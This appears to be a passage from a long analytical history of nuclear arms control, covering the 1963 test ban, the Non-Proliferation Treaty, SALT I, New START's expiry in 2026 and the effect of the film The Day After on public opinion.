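Kennedy still needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had argued in April that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Kimball and Boese (2003) explain in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that he promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

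### Who deserves the credit?

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives protest most of the credit for the treaty, and some of Kennedy's officials agreed. The science adviser Jerome Wiesner credited SANE and another campaign group, Women Strike for Peace. McGeorge Bundy said that "world opinion" was the main cause.

Cousins also carried messages between the two leaders. In April 1963 he spent six hours persuading Khrushchev that the quarrel over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to make a major speech about peace and wrote a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, doubted that the State Department would ever have proposed such a speech. This is good evidence that Cousins mattered, but Kennedy had encouraged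 both of Cousins's visits to Khrushchev, so Cousins was acting partly as an unofficial diplomat.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista emphasises contacts between scientists, especially at the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western researchers discussed arms control privately. He argues that such groups influenced even the closed Soviet government, as Abrams (2001) explains in a review of his book *Unarmed Forces*. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, cites a 1972 Soviet report that listed the test ban among the results of Pugwash proposals. The report came from a participant's papers, so it may exaggerate the movement's influence. In September 1962, scientists at Pugwash had supported automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to monitor a ban. Khrushchev welcomed the idea, but the final treaty did not use them.

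Protest and scientific contacts do not easily explain why the treaty came in 1963. Protesters had been demanding an end to testing since the mid-1950s, and a limited ban had been on offer since 1959. The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a new reason to cooperate, and they mentioned a test ban in the letters that ended it. Even so, Khrushchev did not accept a limited ban for another eight months.

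Khrushchev's quarrel with China may explain the delay. On 18 July Harriman suggested in a cable that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign in order to isolate China. Chinese and Soviet officials were holding bitter talks in Moscow at almost the same time, and China denounced the treaty as "a dirty fraud", according to Time's *Cold War*. Harriman was guessing at Khrushchev's motives, but his explanation fits the timing better than protest does. It still depends on public fear, because refusing to sign could embarrass China only if people around the world cared about fallout.

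Kennedy wanted to make it harder for China to develop a bomb. His government even considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest when Harriman raised the subject, and said that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. He worried more about West Germany and an American plan to give European allies a share in a nuclear fleet.

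The generals accepted the treaty because they could still test underground, although that option had existed in 1959 too. Protest seems to have kept a test ban on the agenda, but the Soviet quarrel with China and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis better explain why Khrushchev accepted a limited ban in 1963.

### Cleaner air and more tests

The three governments that signed the treaty stopped testing in the atmosphere. The totals below come from yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which counts underwater tests as atmospheric.

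| Type of test | Up to the end of 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| American, atmospheric | 217 | 0 |
| American, underground | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet, atmospheric | 219 | 0 |
| Soviet, underground | 2 | 494 |
| French, atmospheric | 4 | 46 |
| Chinese, atmospheric | 0 | 23 |

About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after the treaty. The United States averaged nearly 24 underground tests a year from then until its last, which the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* dates to September 1992.

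Fallout fell quickly. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk reached a monthly high of 38 picocuries per gram of calcium in June 1963, then averaged 20 in the first half of 1964 and about 9 from 1967. Radioactive decay alone would have taken nearly three decades to halve the level, so most of the drop came from the end of the large atmospheric tests. After 1967 the level fell more slowly than it would have through decay alone, which Rosenthal took as a sign that new strontium-90 was still arriving. France and China, which refused to sign the treaty, were still testing in the atmosphere.

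The treaty did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, only 14 months after the signing. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty's success against fallout also weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because the most visible and most hated part of the arms race had disappeared.

### Limits on testing and the risk of war

The treaty restricted nuclear testing but did not forbid the use of nuclear weapons in war, as Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, assured the Joint Chiefs. Khrushchev said that the treaty by itself "cannot avert the danger of war", as reported in Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*. Kennedy called it "a step away from war". It may have reduced the danger indirectly by improving relations and showing that the rivals could reach an agreement. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set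 up in June 1963 addressed the risk of war more directly, since slow messages had made the Cuban crisis harder to manage.

Public fear explains why the treaty banned atmospheric tests, whose fallout contaminated milk, but allowed underground ones. It does not explain why Khrushchev waited until 1963. Deterrence explains little about the choice between atmospheric and underground tests, though the treaty was easier to accept because both sides could keep and improve their arsenals. Chance also affected the negotiations, as the loss of a spy plane ended the 1960 talks just as the two sides were getting closer to agreement.

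The treaty's own effect is harder to isolate. The Soviet Union held no atmospheric tests in 1963 and the United States held only four, so both had largely stopped before it took effect. They had also stopped in 1958 without a treaty, but that pause lasted less than three years, whereas neither tested in the atmosphere again after 1963. The treaty probably helped the second pause last, although that pause was also much easier to keep because both countries could still test underground.

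## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limits on missiles, 1968 to 2026

The test ban of 1963 did not limit how many nuclear weapons the superpowers could build or forbid other countries from building their first. Governments tried to address both problems over the next decade. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles and their defences against missiles. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and the world's stockpile is about a sixth of what it was in 1986. It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused, because governments mostly sign agreements that suit them.

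### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear states: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, these states were to work towards disarmament and help other members acquire peaceful nuclear technology. In return, the other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, an arrangement Argentina called "the disarmament of the disarmed".

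The treaty required the nuclear states to pursue "effective measures" towards disarmament, but it set no dates and did not oblige them to reach an agreement. *What History Can Teach* (2020), by the historian James Cameron, draws on research by Matthew Harries to explain why other countries accepted such vague terms. Enough of them thought the treaty would make them safer, since a country can more easily do without the bomb if its neighbours do too. The offer of technology probably mattered less than people often assume, because members could still work on civil nuclear projects with countries outside the treaty, and the United States was reluctant to cut off important holdouts such as Brazil.

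The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks whether members are keeping their promise. Each non-nuclear member must declare its nuclear material and admit the agency's inspectors, who compare its records with what they find and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. These "safeguards" are meant to catch a government diverting uranium or plutonium to a weapon in time for others to respond.

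Oppenheimer and his colleagues had rejected this kind of system in 1946, because a government that legally owns a fuel plant can later use it to make a bomb. Inspectors could also miss secret work. Iraq belonged to the treaty, but they did not uncover its weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

Even so, no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while under the treaty's safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. North Korea, the only country to withdraw, announced its departure in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. This is a good record, but a country that wants the bomb can still refuse to join the treaty or leave it first.

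### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

By 1960 American officials feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within five to fifteen years, as Miller and Arbatov recall in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?* Kennedy repeated the warning at a press conference in March 1963, speaking of 15 to 25 countries. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five recognised nuclear states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

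The forecast of 25 may have been too high, so the difference between 25 and nine does not measure the treaty's effect. A list by McNamara is more useful because it named countries. He thought West Germany, China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel could all acquire nuclear weapons in the near term. Four of the eight did. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) records that South Africa secretly built six weapons and had dismantled them by July 1991.

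West Germany, Japan, Australia and Sweden never built the bomb, and all four joined the treaty. The four countries that did build it were not members at the time. McNamara's list therefore seems to support the treaty, but we cannot use it to separate the treaty's effect from that of American alliances. Three of the four countries that abstained were also American allies, and none of the four builders had a formal American promise of protection. Britain and France complicate both explanations because they built nuclear weapons despite American protection, though they did so before the treaty existed.

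### Members that may never have wanted the bomb

Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons and the other 80 do not. If only those 80 sign a treaty against nuclear weapons, no member will build a bomb, but the treaty will have changed nothing. Researchers call this a selection problem because countries choose whether to join, and their reasons for joining may also explain what they do afterwards.

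CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why it is hard for researchers to tell which members the treaty restrained. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons. Others did but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then held them back. In some countries, one government joined and a later one regretted it. All of these members have good reason to say that they never wanted nuclear weapons.

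Researchers also have few cases to study, and governments hide their weapons programmes, so a different judgment about when one programme began can change a statistical result. Of 13 quantitative studies, six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate case and used its characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched very similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. For example, if two countries each seemed 70% likely to join but only one did, comparing them is more informative than comparing Sweden with Pakistan.

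In the matched cases, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty, nearly six times the 1.14% chance inside it.

CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, but the matched countries are alike only in ways that Fuhrmann and Lupu could measure. A country that seemed likely to join but stayed out may have had a private reason, such as a secret wish for the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The study is good evidence that membership had an effect, but smaller hidden differences could mean that the effect was well below the sixfold gap.

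### American guarantees and pressure

American policy is the main alternative to the treaty as an explanation for the limited spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend many of the countries most able to build these weapons, which gave them less reason to want their own. It could also threaten to withdraw that protection if they tried to build them.

West Germany shows how this worked before the treaty existed. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union might regard a West German nuclear force as grounds for war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Cameron uses, argues that fear of such a force lay behind Soviet pressure on West Berlin. By 1963 the superpowers had reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The United States agreed to keep a sizeable force in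 West Germany more or less permanently, and West German leaders knew that building a bomb would put this commitment at risk. West Germany did not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1975.

China's first test in October 1964 made both superpowers more anxious, because it showed that a very poor country could build the bomb. An American committee warned that if countries such as India followed, West Germany and others in Europe might too. In 1966 the superpowers compromised to make a treaty possible. The United States gave up its plan for a nuclear fleet shared with its allies and offered West Germany a permanent place on a committee that discussed the alliance's nuclear policy. The Soviet Union stopped demanding that the treaty forbid allied forces from training to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime.

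This history supports Gavin's point that both superpowers had their own reasons to stop the bomb from spreading. It also suggests that the alliance did more than the treaty to keep West Germany non-nuclear. But Sweden stayed non-nuclear without an American guarantee, and American influence did not stop Israel, India or Pakistan from getting the bomb.

The treaty and American pressure may also have strengthened each other. Inspectors could show whether a government was keeping its promise, and other countries found it easier to punish a broken promise than a suspected ambition. The treaty also made it easier for a country such as Sweden to decide against building the bomb, because it could see others doing the same. The treaty probably mattered most to undecided countries, and least to those that had a powerful protector or were determined to build nuclear weapons.

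### Why the superpowers limited their defences

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements, together called SALT I, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two sites for interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles, so neither could defend its whole territory.

The second agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers for five years, at roughly 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States could also have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, if they dismantled older launchers to make room.

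Limiting missile defences can help prevent war because a modest defence is much more useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and one side has interceptors that can stop 90 warheads. If its opponent fires everything, 910 warheads get through. But if the side with the interceptors attacks first and destroys 900 of the opponent's missiles, only 100 remain to retaliate, and the interceptors can stop all but ten.

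Ellsberg's idea of critical risk leads to the same conclusion. If a defence reduces a country's losses when it strikes first, but does little to reduce them when it is struck first, then a weaker suspicion that the enemy will attack is enough to make striking first look worthwhile. If neither side has a large defence, each can expect terrible retaliation even if it strikes first.

Missile defences could also make the arms race worse. The scientist George Rathjens, quoted by Miller and Arbatov, argued in 1969 that extra missiles would defeat extra interceptors and were considerably cheaper. Each country would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles, and both would spend a great deal without becoming safer. Planners didn't know how good the defences of the 1980s would be, so they had to prepare for the worst long before an opponent had built anything.

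### More warheads on the same missiles

SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, so the United States could keep expanding its arsenal without adding a launcher. Nixon's administration expected to have about 3,200 of these warheads when the freeze ended in 1977.

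Multiple warheads also undermined the reason for limiting defences. An attacker with one warhead per missile needs at least one missile for each enemy missile it hopes to destroy. If each side had 1,000 missiles with three accurate warheads apiece, an attacker could target all of the other side's missiles with about a third of its own. This made striking first more tempting. In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks", because negotiators argued about numbers while missiles became faster and more accurate.

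The table gives approximate totals for the world's nuclear warheads. The 1962 figure is from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* and the 1972 figure is from Johnston's Archive's *Nuclear Weapon Milestones (Part 2)*. The other two are from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025), which they keep updating.

| Year | Warheads in the world | Limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals |
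|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 30,900 | None |
| 1972 | 44,000 | SALT I signed in May |
| 1986 | 70,300 | Limits on defences and on some launchers |
| January 2026 | 12,200 | New START, in its last weeks |

These estimates use different methods, and some leave out retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. The Diplomat (2013) gives a total of almost 64,500 for 1986. Brookings puts the number of such retired weapons in the Soviet Union that year at 4,277, enough to explain most of the difference.

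According to the table, the world's stockpile grew by about 1,300 warheads a year in the decade before SALT I and by about 1,900 a year afterwards. If the lower total for 1986 is used, the later growth was about 1,500 a year, still faster than before.

The American arsenal fell from 31,139 warheads in 1965 to 23,368 in 1985, while the Soviet arsenal rose from 6,144 to 38,582, according to Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. No treaty required the American reduction or prevented the Soviet increase. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, point out that arms-control agreements have traditionally not covered stored warheads or short-range weapons, and have not required anyone to destroy warheads.

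The total began to fall after 1986, a year before the superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. Kristensen and colleagues find that the vast majority of the reduction came in the 1990s, and they reject the common official claim that recent treaties caused it. In the autumn of 1991, the American and Soviet presidents, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without negotiating a treaty. The START treaty signed that year required both countries to eliminate long-range launchers and let inspectors watch, which probably made the reductions harder to reverse. But the end of the Cold War seems to have been the main reason for them.

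### Did the theory of stability guide policy?

Strategists call the nuclear balance stable when neither side can gain by striking first. Nixon used this idea to defend SALT I in public, telling Congress that the agreements reduced "the level of fear by reducing the causes of fear", but his private reasons were less idealistic.

According to Cameron, Nixon originally wanted missile defences partly to bargain with them. By 1969 the Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending, and the Senate approved money for the defences by a single vote. The Soviet Union was building missiles rapidly, and Nixon doubted that Congress would pay to keep up. By late 1970 he had made little progress on Vietnam or China and needed a diplomatic success. He privately shared many of his critics' doubts about SALT I, but it was the best deal he could get.

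Nixon's administration kept working on a new land-based missile, submarine missile and bomber, and so did not act as though it had accepted mutual vulnerability. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green found that some American policymakers hoped to use such weapons to limit the damage in a nuclear war. Others valued the weapons mainly as a sign to allies that the United States would still defend them. Nixon himself doubted this promise. A few weeks before he signed SALT I, he said that no president could "risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn".

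Cameron concludes that the search for stability alone cannot explain arms control. The superpowers also used arms control to keep Germany under control, prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and deal with discontent at home. He argues that the new American weapons, which Schelling thought dangerous, helped reassure allies who might otherwise have built their own.

This evidence about Nixon's motives is convincing, because his private remarks contradict his public reasons. It is a weaker argument against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited exactly the weapons that were dangerous according to the theory and could have reduced the danger whatever his motives were. Nixon also gave up little by signing it, since Congress was already reluctant to pay for defences. The freeze on launchers probably restrained the Soviet Union more, because its missile force had been growing quickly,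 but Soviet leaders then added warheads instead.

Later events did not fully match the theory's prediction that defences would lead to larger arsenals. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but the Russian stockpile fell from 7,000 warheads in 2005 to 4,310 in 2020, according to Atomic Archive. One possible reason is that American defences remained far too small to stop a Russian attack. A bigger system would test the prediction better. In May 2026 China and Russia warned that Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's planned missile-defence system, would have "serious negative consequences for international security", the South China Morning Post reported.

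### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on either country's nuclear arsenal. Verification had already broken down, and the two governments had not exchanged the required data since 2023, when Russia suspended its participation.

Russia had offered to keep the main limits temporarily. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, recorded just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After those six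 months, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue. At the end of September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

China has not agreed to limits either. In April, its chief disarmament official said it had "no interest" in the multilateral talks proposed by the United States, which he accused of shifting its own responsibilities onto others. Trump said he discussed nuclear arms control with President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin,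 agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but it mentions no new limits on weapons.

The United States and Russia could both quickly deploy more warheads from storage. In June, the Washington Times (2026) reported that Russia could put more warheads on each modernised missile, and that the United States could do the same or reactivate empty launchers. By September all three powers were seeking larger deployed arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

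The number of usable warheads had begun to rise before New START expired. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 9,745 in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier, although part of the increase reflects a new assessment of Russian forces. The total including retired weapons was still falling, but only because the United States and Russia were dismantling old ones. China had about 620 warheads, up from 600. All nine nuclear states were modernising their arsenals.

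### The review conference of 2026

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the failure largely to one sentence, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards.

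The five recognised nuclear states quarrelled but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The final draft no longer mentioned a successor to New START or promises not to use nuclear weapons first, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). This supports the old complaint that the nuclear states take their own obligations under the treaty less seriously than those of other states.

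The treaty still binds its 191 parties despite this failure, because their legal obligations did not depend on the document. Members also failed to agree in 2015 and 2022, and none withdrew as a result. The dispute with Iran is a more serious test. The agency's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and two nuclear-armed states then attacked Iran, a member without nuclear weapons. If Iran never builds a bomb, it will be hard to say whether inspection or military pressure stopped it. Other governments may conclude that belonging to the treaty offers little protection.

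### What an expired treaty can reveal

If New START was holding down the number of deployed warheads, that number should now rise. Ten months is too short to tell whether it will. Both countries have struggled to produce new weapons. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia's new heavy missile is more than eight years late, and that its American counterpart is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. A slow start might therefore reflect production problems more than a wish for restraint. Loading stored warheads onto existing missiles would be faster, but outsiders would find it harder to detect now that the treaty's declarations have ended.

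Even a clear increase in weapons would not by itself show that the treaty had kept numbers down. China's expansion and the war in Ukraine give the United States and Russia reasons to build more with or without a treaty. This is the selection problem in reverse, because governments are most likely to let a treaty lapse when they no longer want its limits.

The loss of information is easier to attribute to the treaty's end. New START's declarations gave analysts official figures for deployed forces, and without them analysts rely more on estimates. Military planners have satellites and spies, but they too are less certain about what the other side is doing. Miller and Arbatov count this kind of uncertainty among the causes of the original arms race.

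### Treaties, alliances and domestic pressure

The evidence that a treaty caused restraint is strongest for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because similar countries behaved differently inside and outside it. Deterrence also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build them. But deterrence does not explain why Sweden, which had no such guarantee, gave up the option of building them.

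Public pressure helps explain why Nixon needed an agreement in 1972, though Americans were reacting mainly to Vietnam and the cost of new weapons, not to a renewed fear of nuclear war. This pressure did not stop either government from adding warheads. SALT I seems to have changed which kinds of weapons the superpowers built more than how many they built.

None of these agreements explains why the superpowers never fought a nuclear war. The superpowers avoided one when the world had about 31,000 warheads and their arsenals had no limits, and they still avoided one when it had about 70,000 and several limits were in force. Smaller arsenals would have made a war less destructive, but the stockpile figures give little sign that they would have made one less likely.

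## The Day After, the war scare of 1983 and the missile treaty of 1987

In December 1987, when the world's nuclear stockpile was close to its peak, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missile. Less than five years earlier, Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". A popular explanation for his change of course is *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that roughly 100 million Americans watched in November 1983. Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) makes this claim in its title. Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, writes that the film "almost surely contributed" to a faster end to the Cold War. People also use the story to argue for making a film about AI, as in the online essay *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*.

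This claim is easier to test than most claims about public fear, because researchers questioned people before and after the broadcast and Reagan recorded his reaction in his diary.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 1982 | Supporters of a nuclear freeze rally in New York |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan proposes a defence against nuclear missiles |
| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet warning system reports an American attack by mistake |
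| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds the exercise Able Archer |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks on missiles in Europe |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech on the Soviet Union |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| 26 April 1986 | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl |
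| 11–12 October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Reykjavik |
| 8 December 1987 | They sign the missile treaty in Washington |

### The Freeze and the missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO, the American-led alliance, decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Of these, 108 were Pershing IIs, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, leaving Soviet commanders very little time to check whether a warning was real.

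Reagan took office in 1981 and increased military spending. Some of his officials said that Americans could survive a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones of the Defense Department recommended sheltering in a ditch covered with doors and dirt, and said everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around", as Overpeck (2012) recalls in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* Near the end of Reagan's first year, 63% of Americans saw a real chance of a nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years, according to TIME's *America's Fretful Mood*.

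The Freeze movement grew out of a 1980 proposal by the defence researcher Randall Forsberg. It asked both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was easy to explain and did not require either side to disarm first. The New York rally of June 1982 drew hundreds of thousands of people according to Overpeck, and more than a million according to Powell's *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023). That November, freeze proposals won in eight states. Reagan said that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders. TIME called this totally unsupported, but found that 39% of Americans agreed with him.

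Up to eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze in 1982, but about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected one that October. The freeze movement was past its peak by the time ABC showed *The Day After*.

In October 1983 well over a million people demonstrated in West European cities against the new missiles, but the deployment went ahead. West Germany's parliament approved it on 22 November, and the first Pershing IIs began arriving the next day. But European protest had already influenced what the United States offered the Soviet Union. In November 1981 Reagan had proposed a "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and similar older missiles. European peace campaigners had been demanding something similar.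 Some American officials liked the offer partly because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it, and it did.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Just over three weeks later, a computer at a warning centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more.

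The computer was analysing data from satellites designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American silos. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the warning.

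Petrov, a Soviet officer, could not launch missiles, so WNYC Studios' *The Day After, Today* overstates his authority when it credits him with averting disaster by double-checking before retaliating. If he had reported the computer's warning as real, his commanders and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to decide whether to respond. But they would have had only minutes, and another officer might have trusted the computer. The incident is evidence that luck played a role, but it cannot explain why Reagan's policy changed, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

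### A film that worried the White House

*The Day After* follows people in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a Soviet nuclear attack. A crisis over Berlin grows into a war in Europe, and viewers never learn which side launched its long-range missiles first. The Defense Department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, so the filmmakers worked without its help. ABC called the film apolitical, but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that the network was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar".

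Supporters of the Freeze obtained advance copies of *The Day After* and organised viewing parties. One campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives feared that the film would help the Freeze, and some urged a boycott of its advertisers.

White House staff also expected the film to matter. Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, warned in *The Day After*, a memo to the presidential adviser Edwin Meese, that the film "could have a significant effect on public opinion" (Hopkins, 1983). He wanted Reagan to speak on television for five minutes just before the broadcast. His draft of the speech had Reagan call for the superpowers eventually to dismantle all their nuclear weapons and argue that everything in the film could still happen under a nuclear freeze, because thousands of warheads would remain.

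Hopkins advised conservatives not to attack the film or argue about details. He wrote that a full-scale nuclear war "would end civilization as we know it" and that the film could settle whether such a war was winnable. Reagan did not give the speech. Instead, his secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC immediately after the film and said it showed why nuclear war was unacceptable and why the United States had long tried to deter it.

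### What viewers thought before and after

*The Day After* had no measurable effect on Americans' views of nuclear policy. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) cites more than a dozen papers that looked for a change in the policies people preferred and found none. Their samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and their follow-up surveys came minutes, days or months after the broadcast.

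Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. They also checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or armaments, and no new antinuclear campaign followed. Unexpectedly, it helped Reagan, as people rallied round their president. Shultz's appearance may have contributed, since he presented the film as support for existing policy.

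Polls taken over a longer period also show little effect. Powell compares surveys that repeatedly asked Americans how much they worried about nuclear war. The share who worried "a lot" was 51% in June 1983, 59% in late September and 60% in early December. Most of the increase came before the broadcast, probably because of the airliner shootdown. Two random samples of about 1,000 people can easily differ by four points through chance, so the final one-point rise could easily be chance too.

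Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion because they asked about more than policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving it lower and had less desire to survive it. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it, yet more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities.

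Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Non-viewers were a poor control group because they had read the same newspapers and heard the same arguments. If publicity about the film affected both groups equally, comparing them would show no effect. Viewers had also chosen to watch, so they may already have differed from non-viewers.

*When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) shows how confusing such comparisons can be. Steyaert and his colleagues tested 63 students before and after they watched the film and also questioned 316 who had not seen it. They expected the film to make viewers less willing to act, because it frightened them without offering a solution. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, but non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, perhaps because the public debate made them think about it without showing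 them what it would look like. Most other studies did not find this pattern, so it may not apply beyond these students.

The astronomer Carl Sagan had publicised the theory of nuclear winter three weeks before the broadcast. He and his colleagues predicted that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight, and that the resulting cold would kill crops. By November 1985, 63% of Americans said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war, up from 53% in March 1982. Both the film and Sagan's theory could have contributed to that increase.

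Fiske explains the general pattern by salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds. When an issue becomes more salient, people's existing feelings about it tend to grow stronger. About 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so there were few left to persuade, and the film offered them no policy. The extra attention faded after several weeks. A 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, also found that viewers became more anxious but did not change their views on policy.

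The pattern also held for *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series with the opposite politics, about a Soviet occupation of the United States. William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors, surveyed people before and after it aired, and EPPC (1987), a conservative research institute, reported the results. The share who thought the country spent too much on its military went from 45% to 42%, and the share who thought it spent too little stayed at 15%.

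These results contradict the common belief that *The Day After* turned the public against nuclear weapons. In *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after “The Day After”* (2018), Physicians for Social Responsibility, a campaign group that had promoted the film, still credited it with "a major role" in shaping opinion. Some viewers did contact such groups, mainly for information. ABC received about 1,000 calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers.

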